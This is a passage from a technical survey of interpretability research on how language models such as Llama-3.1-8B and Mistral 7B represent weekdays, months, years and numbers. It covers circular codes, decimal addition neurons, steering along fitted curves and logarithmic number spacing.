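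Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers on the months, 17 are exactly one month too early. This pattern is equally consistent with rotating slightly too little around a circle and with computing a slightly low sum.

The interventions took place at the token for the starting day or month. The researchers reduced the activations there to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with each day at coordinates

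(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

where α is the number of the day, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. For months, they divided by 12 instead. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside that plane to its average over all prompts. If the plane carries the day, a question about two days after Monday should now get the answer for the new starting day.

In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing two dimensions and setting the rest to their average values shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with the one from a prompt about the other day. This intervention usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

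The plane from the SAE clusters also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle fitted directly to the task raised the new answer's score above the old one's by an average of 2.58 logits (the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities), compared with 2.01 for the SAE plane. When the researchers applied both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the fitted circle had no effect, while the SAE plane still gave 2.32. The SAE plane's greater robustness is reassuring because the SAE was not trained on the task.

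These experiments leave little doubt that the plane encodes the identity of the day, but they provide less evidence about the role of the circular order. The main intervention only moves the activation between the positions of known days. An equivalent intervention would also work if the seven days were scattered across the plane, as long as later layers could tell the points apart. Engels and colleagues also tested positions that normal inputs don't reach, by sweeping the angle through a full circle and the radius from zero to twice its usual value at layer 5 of Mistral. The answer depended mainly on the angle, but this would also happen if the model only distinguished seven sectors of the plane.

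### The dial hypothesis

A circle would be useful for arithmetic if the model could rotate it. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes how this works in a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues had trained only on modular, or clock-face, addition. The network represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. It can do this by multiplying sines and cosines, because

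cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

On a twelve-month dial with January at 30° and December at 360°, August is at 240°. Adding six months, or 180°, gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February, so wrapping past December takes no extra step.

Engels and colleagues suggested that Mistral might do something similar, based on its activations at the last token of the prompt, where it has to produce its answer. The leading principal components there showed no circle for the answer. The researchers then subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone or the number of days alone. At layer 25, what remained formed a very clear circle, with the seven possible answers in order.

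However, the model has largely computed the answer by this layer. If its vector for the answer "Friday" resembles its vector for the word "Friday", the answers will form a circle regardless of how the model computed them. To find out whether the model rotates anything, researchers have to look at the point where it combines the starting day with the number of days.

### Where August meets six

Feucht and colleagues looked for this point in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time, and sums of two numbers up to 100. With offsets of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. With offsets of up to two cycles, accuracy fell to 65%, 71% and 71%.

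The errors are some evidence against the dial hypothesis. If the model rotated a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. But Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the answer came before the end of the year, and only 68% of those whose sum was between one and two years. This is only suggestive, because the latter questions also involve larger offsets on average. In the earlier study by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B missed only one of 144 month questions, although more than half of the 144 pass December. That study used a different prompt and counted only month names as possible answers, so the two results are hard to compare.

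Feucht and colleagues obtained more direct, causal evidence with distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to use in activation patching. The method keeps the model fixed and uses many pairs of prompts to adjust a small set of directions until swapping the activations along them changes the answer as predicted. For example, one set should carry only the starting month, so swapping its activations from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October. They searched for separate directions for the starting month, the offset and the answer, all at the last token, and tested them on held-out pairs.

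In the August question, the months are on their circle at the word "August" in every layer. The offset, "six", reaches the last token at around layer 15, and information about August follows by layer 18. In each transformer layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the attention step and processes each token separately. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping eight dimensions changed the starting month as predicted in 93% of test pairs, and swapping another eight did the same for the offset in 98%. Just after this MLP, the success rate for the starting month had fallen by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer worked in 85% of pairs. The MLP in layer 18 therefore appears to combine August and six into a result.

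Layer 18 is also the critical layer for weekdays, hours and plain sums. But a circle for the answer did not appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The absence of a circle at layer 18 is weaker evidence than what the result at that layer contains. Feucht and colleagues looked for a circle only in the top five principal components, and Engels and colleagues had already found that a circle at this position can stay hidden until one subtracts the contributions of the two inputs.

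### Fourteen, then February

If the result is an ordinary number, it should be interchangeable with the result of a sum. Feucht and colleagues took the activation from "6+8=" at layer 18 and patched the directions for the answer into month questions. The model should then answer February, whatever the original question was. For sums and months in general, this worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. It worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours too. The search trained the directions for each task separately, so it never optimised them for exchanges between tasks.

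They also did the reverse, patching the result of "six months after August" into a sum. The model then tended to output 14. Across all month questions, it gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suspect these occur because calendar questions never need a hundreds digit. The intervention never made a month name more likely.

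This exchange also separates the two hypotheses. On a twelve-month dial, sums of 3 and 15 both end at March, so they can't be told apart. But when Feucht and colleagues patched such results into a sum, the model produced different numbers, so layer 18 had not yet discarded the extra year. The model often had the right sum even when its final answer was wrong. On questions it had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of the tests. In those cases, the mistake must come later, when the model has to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June.

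The sum has its own circular code. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to predict the sine and cosine of the total at every period up to 150. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out, in line with earlier findings about decimal codes for plain numbers. When they applied the same probes to the calendar questions, they again found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. The table compares where three totals fall on these circles and on a twelve-month dial, with zero at 0°.

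| Period | Total of 14 (August + 6) | Total of 2 | Total of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 288° | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 144° | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 252° | 36° | 72° |
| 12 (the dial) | 60° | 60° | 120° |

Totals of 2 and 14 both mean February. The dial puts them in the same place, but the decimal code separates them. Totals of 4 and 14 mean April and February, but they share a last digit, so they coincide at periods of 2, 5 and 10. To tell them apart, the model must get the tens digit from somewhere else, such as the period of 20, where the two are on opposite sides of the circle.

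Feucht and colleagues also used the probes to set the total directly. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. On average, this moved the probability to the intended month, weekday or hour, even though the probes came from plain sums. But the change required a radius ten times the natural one and still failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The decimal circles influence the answer, but later layers evidently use other information too.

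### The 28 neurons

An MLP consists of neurons that each add a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to their activation. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose vectors point largely into the directions for the answer. On plain sums, 28 neurons passed their threshold, about 0.2% of the layer. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. They chose the threshold by eye, so the exact number means little. The overlap and the effect of switching the neurons off matter more.

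| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All other neurons in the MLP off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The calendar rows cover offsets of up to one cycle, and the unmodified model's scores differ slightly from the earlier ones. The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to all four tasks. Without them, the model still does much better than guessing, so other components must also contribute. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 mainly reduced accuracy on sums of two large numbers.

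Each of these neurons has a tuning curve that repeats at a fixed interval, so they are not narrow units. A neuron with a period of 10 that responds to 06:00 also responds to 16:00. The neurons form separate groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with that period.

The structure of the MLP helps to explain how they add. Each neuron takes two readings of the incoming activation h, using the vectors g and u, and multiplies them:

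activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive values through and mostly suppresses negative ones. About 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting value and the other for the offset. For example, in one neuron with a period of 5, the first reading responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The sine and cosine formula for adding angles uses products of this kind.

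Each group of neurons represents the total jointly, not through any single neuron. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons in each group add up to a vector that points roughly to the position of 22 on that group's circle. Two neurons with a period of 2 track whether the total is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two in the month task, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The short periods therefore seem to help separate the correct answer from nearby ones. The model adds on circles in this sense, but their periods suit decimal digits rather than the calendar.

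Months provide the clearest evidence for this account. The hour questions already contain numbers, so it is less surprising that the model treats them as sums. The evidence from weekdays is the least clear, because it is uncertain which number the model assigns to each day. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering with the probes worked best if Saturday counted as 0. These numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 share the same position in cycles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. But the researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the weekdays.

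### Reading a circle without turning it

The two studies intervened at different positions. Engels and colleagues did so at the word for the starting day or month in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues mainly studied the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, where the answer forms. Both can be right if the model uses the circle to help identify the starting month and a decimal sum to do the arithmetic.

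When Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average, the answer still followed the new day or month. So if Llama 3 8B adds in the same way as its successor, its later layers must be able to convert August's position on the circle into something that works as an 8. Neither study shows how this happens. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how the model then turns 14 into February, the step where the circle of months returns. The circle that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral's answers at layer 25 could come from the same kind of late conversion, since it appeared after the model had largely computed the answer.

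So models "use" the circle in the limited sense that moving a representation to a different position on it changes the answer, because the position identifies the day or month. In Llama-3.1-8B, there is good evidence against the stronger claim that the model finds the answer by rotating that same circle. The evidence doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from rotation, because the model still answers many questions without the 28 neurons.

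Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models work in the same way. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circle for each decimal digit of a number in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral could therefore plausibly use decimal addition for calendar questions, but testing this would require exchanging results between its sums and its calendar questions. The calendar tasks covered only steps forward in time. Models might use the circle differently to count back four months from July, or to work out how many months separate July from September.

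## Whether positions between known values mean anything

If an activation moves from Tuesday's position on the weekday circle to Wednesday's, the model's answer changes to match. The effect of stopping halfway, where the curve is only interpolated, is less clear. That point might represent a time between the two days, an even chance of either, or nothing.

Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the view that every point on a fitted curve corresponds to a meaningful value. Researchers who work with such curves hold this view with varying confidence. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope". *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) presents a method for following curved paths but does not claim that a truly smooth manifold exists, because its data are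 finite and clustered.

### Drawing the curve and moving along it

The cubic spline passes exactly through every average activation. It has a separate cubic polynomial between each pair of neighbouring averages, and adjacent polynomials have the same slope and curvature where they meet. The spline is periodic for weekdays and months, so the last polynomial joins the first just as smoothly, but its two ends don't join for letters and ages.

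The curve is therefore smooth by construction, whatever the model does. If the seven days are evenly spaced along the spline's coordinate, the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday is always

0.60(Tue + Wed) − 0.13(Mon + Thu) + 0.04(Sun + Fri) − 0.02 Sat

where each name stands for that day's average activation. The weights would be the same for any seven vectors, so seven animals in alphabetical order would also produce a smooth loop. When the averages lie evenly on a circle, this midpoint is at 99.8% of the circle's radius, while the midpoint of a straight line between the two days is at 90%.

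To steer along the curve, Gupta and colleagues replace an activation a with

x = a + σ(u) − c

where c is the average for the day in the prompt and σ(u) is the point on the spline at position u. If the prompt mentions Tuesday and u is Wednesday's position, this adds the difference between the two averages and keeps everything else about the prompt. Other values of u move the activation to points between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues use a slightly different method. They fit the spline within the first 64 principal components, replace those components with a point on the curve, and leave the rest of the activation alone.

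### Smooth changes near the output

Wurgaft and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the prompt in layer 28 of 32. Four of their tasks were simple additions with weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice. In two others, the model had to learn the geometry from the prompt. They assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 nouns, from which it could infer which nouns were neighbours. For these two tasks, they fitted a sheet instead of a curve.

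They also fitted a second curve or sheet to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to all possible answers, then measured the distances between these averages. If the two geometries match, distances along the activation curve should be proportional to distances along the output curve. The table shows how closely these distances correlate, and how closely straight-line distances between activations correlate with the same output distances. The last two columns show how far the outputs were from the natural output curve during steering, summed over 50 steps.

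| Task | Values | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |
| Grid | 25 | 0.99 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Cylinder | 81 | 0.99 | 0.81 | – | – |

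Some of these correlations are less informative than they look. For weekdays, months, letters and the grid, Wurgaft and colleagues added points between the averages, taking them from the two splines rather than from running the model, so the correlation partly compares one interpolation with another. For ages and the cylinder they used only real averages, which makes the result for ages the most convincing of the four additions.

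Steering tests the intermediate points directly. In one task the outputs shifted in order through neighbouring letters, and similar shifts appeared in the other tasks. On the grid, steering could move the output vertically without changing its horizontal position. Steering in a straight line made the outputs stray about 2.8 times as far on average as steering along the curve. The shape of the path may not account for the whole difference, because straight-line steering also replaced the entire activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 components.

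The researchers also chose a smooth path through the outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activation paths they found were closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

These results show that the curve is a good guide for steering, but they don't settle what the intermediate points mean. In the grid task, nothing lies between two unrelated nouns, yet steering from one to the other still changes the output smoothly. The steering happens so late in the network that little remains except to turn the activation into a score for each token and the scores into probabilities. If the scores change steadily, the probabilities change gradually, even if no text ever produces the activations in between. For example, if Wednesday's score minus Tuesday's rises steadily from −4 to 4 along a path,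 Wednesday's share of their combined probability is 2% at the start, 12% a quarter of the way along, 50% in the middle, 88% at three quarters and 98% at the end.

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the geometry. They acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly, and they leave to future work the quantities that the model uses partway through a computation.

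### Steps from an early layer

Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, which leaves most of the model's layers to process the change. They changed the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and measured the effect at the full stop. Weekday names get only 2.1% of the next-token probability there, compared with 73.9% in the questions from the earlier study. This difference matters because a question whose answer must be a weekday could itself force the model to settle on one.

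As the activation moved around the ring at constant speed, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. A plot of the total change against position on the ring looks like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother line. The steps became sharper from layer 3 to layer 31, so they develop gradually within the network rather than appearing only when the model picks a token.

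The researchers then measured sensitivity at individual points, because earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect, separated by more sensitive boundaries. They used the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate at layer 28 changes with each coordinate at layer 2. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures sensitivity across all directions. They calculated this on a grid of 56 angles and 17 radii and found seven minima, one at each weekday. The low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

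The size of the effect depends heavily on direction. This table shows how many times more sensitive the models were at points between days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
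| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

In Llama and Mistral, the boundaries mainly resist movement from one day to the next and have a weaker effect in other directions. In GPT-2 XL, only movement around the ring shows a clear pattern.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the test on the earlier study's questions, such as which day is two days after Monday. Steering the starting day at layer 2 again produced steps, and steering the answer position at layer 28 again produced a smooth change. Steering the starting day stopped working by layer 22, while steering the answer position did not work before layer 18. The smooth result therefore reflects an answer the model has nearly finished computing, while the steps reflect how the model processes the starting day.

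### Time of day, uncertainty and ordinary text

Steps alone don't rule out intermediate values, because some inputs might still produce activations between those for neighbouring days. Phrases that mention the time of day are the obvious candidates, since Engels and colleagues saw small shifts with phrases such as "very early on Monday".

Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but the largest shift was only 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring, mostly along a direction almost at right angles to it.

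They then tested whether the model uses the small shift, with prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the ring represented the passing hours, moving halfway to the next day should change the predicted time by about twelve hours. It changed it by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). Next they took the difference between activations for late and early times of day, removed the part along the ring, and steered by the same distance along what was left. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The weekday token therefore carries the time of day, but the model reads it from a direction outside the ring.

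This is strong evidence against the continuous reading, but the original shifts came from Mistral 7B, while the retest used Llama-3.1-8B. The steering test also covers only predictions of the hour, so the small shift along the ring could still affect something else.

A position between two days could also represent uncertainty about which one is right, which would fit the smooth shift of probability under late steering. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. As the preference became more even, the activation at the full stop moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. At an even split, the average radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence fully favoured one day. For days two apart, the average fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius,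 while the angle to the nearest weekday hardly changed.

The model seems to represent an uncertain day as a weaker version of one of the two candidates. When the sentence favoured the other candidate, 76% to 95% of the activations lined up with that day. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. The result is clear for candidates two or three days apart, but the clusters for neighbouring days are too close to separate cleanly. This leaves some doubt about pairs such as Monday and Tuesday, where an intermediate position would make most sense.

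Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for anything in ordinary text that fills the gaps between days. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in a weekday. At first the gaps seemed to be filled, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

To see where this scatter came from, they replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. Subtracting the average removes any shift that the preceding text causes equally for all days, but would leave a rotation around the ring. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven separate clusters, so the preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring rather than rotated it.

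### How strong the case for seven states is

The output vocabulary contains weekday names but no words for points between them. The weekday names amplify the steps but do not fully explain them. When Gupta and colleagues removed the names from the output by setting their scores to minus infinity, the steps became much smaller but did not disappear. Random sets of other tokens also showed the pattern, and the tokens with the strongest sevenfold pattern were no more similar to the weekday names than random tokens were.

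Gupta and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity or whether these regions reliably mark natural activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity at a single point could not distinguish real activations from artificial ones with similar statistics. Sensitivity along the path between two points was more informative, because two real activations usually had a barrier of high sensitivity between them, while two artificial ones did not. The height of this barrier separated real pairs from artificial pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

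The weekday ring has barriers of this kind, which supports treating the days as separate states. But Finlayson and colleagues took their activations from random places in unrelated documents, so barriers may separate almost any two distinct pieces of text. A better test of continuity would be to check whether barriers also separate close neighbours on a quantity with many values, such as 71 and 72 degrees.

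Another weakness is that Gupta and colleagues found the steps at layer 2 but searched ordinary text at layer 28. In the arithmetic questions, changes to the weekday token had stopped affecting the answer by layer 22, so clusters at layer 28 are weak evidence of what the model used earlier. At layer 2, the activation is still close to the embedding of one of seven words, so we would expect separate states.

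The benchmark *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) does not help to decide between the two views. It steers models towards random points on the weekday spline, including points between the days. A language model then judges whether the output mentions a day, is fluent and follows the instruction, and the benchmark also scores how evenly the outputs cover the days. In Gemma-3-27B, the spline scored 1.93 out of 2, better than any other method. But when a model is steered to a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the output gets full marks on the first criterion if it mentions any day at all, so seven separate states could score as well as a continuous ring. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spline scored 1.71, while flat subspaces through the average of the weekday activations scored up to 1.81, so getting a model to produce the days does not seem to require following the curve.

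For weekdays, the evidence favours seven states in a meaningful order, but this may not extend to other quantities. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because they have only seven values, each with its own word.

### Quantities with real values in between

Bhalla and colleagues had already steered along quantities with many more values, including ages and temperatures. For temperature, they sorted 150 sentences such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" into five to ten ranges and averaged the activations in each range at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. As they steered in small steps along straight lines between neighbouring averages, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and in order.

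This case is more promising than the weekdays. Real temperatures lie between the averages of two ranges, and the model still has a dozen layers after layer 19 that could push the activation back to a state it normally produces. But the experiment was not designed to find steps. Each range contains 15 to 30 temperatures, and there were only five to ten intermediate points between averages, so moving from one point to the next could skip several temperatures and any plateaus at them. Words like "chilly" and "warm" also have vague boundaries, so their probabilities could change gradually even if each temperature had its own separate state. Bhalla and colleagues ran the same experiment with colour codes, but they did not check whether individual activations fill the space between the averages in any of these cases.

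The clearest examples of meaningful intermediate points come from images. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley, where the car's position is continuous. When they moved the network's activation along a fitted curve, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they moved it along a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. The frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between the activation and output curves in this task, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position. Both curves therefore came from the same activations.

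*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports a similar test of models that process both images and text. One sequence of eleven images changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, another from a line to a square, and a third from a standing to a lying man. The activations moved along a roughly straight line between the two end concepts, which is consistent with continuity. Training on words could have collapsed the images into a few separate categories, so the result was not guaranteed. Still, a gradual change in the activations is less surprising when the input changes gradually. The test also doesn't show whether the model treats the activations along the line as intermediate values.

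Testing whether intermediate positions mean anything is harder with text, because temperatures in whole degrees reach the model as a fixed list of numbers. One could compare 72, 72.5 and 73 degrees. If the model represents temperature continuously, the activation for 72.5 should fall between the other two, and steering from 72 to 73 at an early layer should pass through it with no abrupt change in the model's output on either side.

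## Years, dates and other values written in digits

Language models receive years, temperatures and most other quantities with many values as digits, so each value has two kinds of neighbour. The year 1984 is next to 1985 in time, but as a string of digits it is equally close to 1985 and 1994, since each differs from it by one digit. Both kinds of closeness help with prediction, because a text about 1984 is likely to mention the same people and machines as one about 1985, and the digits matter for copying a year or subtracting one from another. The residual stream holds a sum of many parts, so a single vector can encode both the time and the digits.

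### How models split 1984

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and tokenisers differ in how they split a year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, note that GPT-2 has a single token for each year of the twentieth century, because those years are common in text, but splits most other years in two. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, compared newer tokenisers. Llama 3 groups digits in threes from the left, while Gemma and Qwen give each digit its own token.

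| Model | Tokens for 1732 | Tokens for 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17, 32 | 1984 |
| Llama 3 | 173, 2 | 198, 4 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 1, 7, 3, 2 | 1, 9, 8, 4 |

These models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers usually read a year at its last token. Llama 3, for example, splits 1984 into "198" and "4", and the vector at "198" can't contain information about the 4. In both Llama 3 and Gemma, the last token is "4", and before the first attention layer its vector is the same for every year that ends in 4. Information about the other digits can reach it only through attention. Years with the same final digit therefore have similar vectors in the earliest layers, and the model must have computed any ordered curve at this position.

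Engels et al. and Modell et al. both studied twentieth-century years in GPT-2, where each of these years is a single token, like the name of a month. A curve of these years can therefore already exist in the embeddings. Karkada et al. reported that Gemma's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar, as we would expect when a model has to assemble the year from digits.

### Which year comes later

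Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small compares years. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. On average, the total probability of valid endings exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points.

To find the components responsible, they replaced the inputs to one component at a time with those from a sentence whose start year ended in 01. A component that had been using the 32 would then favour endings that are too early. A few attention heads copy the two digits to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in the last four of the model's twelve layers use them. Two of these MLPs directly raise the scores of numbers above 32, and the MLP in the last layer mainly raises the scores of roughly the first fifty numbers after 32. When only this circuit received the real sentence and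 everything else received the 01 version, the model kept 89.5% of its original score. The summed outputs of the ten most important neurons in one of the MLPs approximate the comparison, though no single neuron performs it.

In a plot of two principal components, the activations entering these MLPs lie in order of start year. The interventions don't support the idea that the model uses this order as a number line to compare years. Deleting the plotted dimensions barely changed the model's performance. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the output of the attention heads lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues note that the circuit could work as a lookup table, in which the MLPs have memorised which numbers are greater than 32.

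The circuit also has little to do with time. GPT-2 uses nearly the same components to complete a price range that starts at $1732. When it has to fill in the start year of a war that ended in 1732, it still favours later years. The start and end years in the original task always share a century, so the task only requires comparing their last two digits.

### Larger numbers lie closer together

Several later studies examined the spacing between representations of different numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reduced activations to a single line and found that the spacing shrinks as numbers grow, as on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes at the last token of a number to predict its logarithm. Such probes can work on many kinds of curve, so they don't show how the representations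 are spaced.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between activations directly. The study used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, placed each in five sentences and averaged the activations. It then fitted the distance between two numbers in several ways, including

d = a + b·|n₁ − n₂|  and  d = a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|

In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the logarithmic formula explained 83% to 88% of the variation in the distances, while the linear formula explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic formula also fit better in every layer examined in the second half of both Llama and Mistral 7B. Other researchers had concluded from linear probes that the spacing was linear, but Cacioli argues that a smooth logarithmic curve is straight enough locally for such probes to work.

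Models may space numbers logarithmically because small numbers are far more common in text. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n fell roughly as n^(−0.77). A system with limited capacity to represent a quantity can reduce its errors by giving more of that capacity to common values, and for frequencies close to 1/n the best spacing is logarithmic. This explanation fits the data, but the study didn't test it by training models on text with a different distribution of numbers.

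Cacioli also checked whether the spacing only reflects how many digits a number has. The logarithm accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%. But the experiment could hardly have detected a code for the final digit, because 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in zero. Cacioli did not run a further check for repeating patterns, which was planned only in case the simple formulas fitted poorly.

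It is unclear whether the model uses the logarithmic spacing to compare numbers. Moving activations along the direction of increasing magnitude in layer 5 of Llama changed its comparisons four times as much as moving them in random directions, although the shift was only 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it changed them 1.2 times as much. The test covered only one direction, so the later layers could still use magnitude in some other way.

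Durations and distances were also spaced logarithmically, but both models compared them no better than chance. One reason may be that the questions mixed units. Different durations in the same unit had more similar activations than equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes. The activations therefore partly reflect how a quantity is written rather than its size.

### Years measured from the present

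On a logarithmic scale that starts at zero, years would be almost evenly spaced, because 1984 and 1985 differ by only 0.05%. Years can still bunch together if the scale starts near the present, like the one that Modell and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 small, where recent decades take up more space. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, and fitted the ratings with the distance

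d(i, j) = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

where R is a reference year, which they set to 2025. If the two years lie on opposite sides of R, the logarithms add instead.

This distance fitted the ratings of most models better than the ordinary logarithmic distance did. When the prompt called the same digits numbers instead of years, the ordinary logarithmic distance fitted most models best. The models therefore treat the same digits differently depending on whether they stand for a date. Li and colleagues also estimated the reference year from the ratings themselves. For the five models with a relatively clear reference year, the estimates ranged from 2010 to 2024, so 2025 is only an approximation.

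Li and colleagues also looked inside the ten open models for MLP neurons that respond more strongly to a value labelled as a year than to the same value labelled as a number. In typical cases, 0.67% to 1.71% of neurons did so. In the larger models, the average activation of the 1,000 clearest of these neurons was lowest near the present and rose towards both the distant past and the distant future. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation in this average for past years. Choosing the best of many layers inflates this figure, and an average over neurons doesn't show the tuning curve of any single neuron.

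Linear probes showed that early layers mainly encoded the ordinary logarithmic distance between two years, while the distance relative to 2025 became easier to read in later layers. This second distance largely replaced the first in the Qwen models, while both remained in the larger Llama models. In several large models, later layers also encoded the edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one year into the other. The edit distance is one between 1984 and 1994 but four between 1999 and 2000. The probes were applied at the end of a prompt about two years, so they show how models represent a comparison, which may differ from how they represent each year individually.

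### Numbers on a helix

The clearest evidence for a repeating code comes from experiments with consecutive numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a as a line combined with four circles:

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

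B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and the matrix C gives each a direction in activation space. With only one circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, or corkscrew, so the researchers call the full shape a generalised helix.

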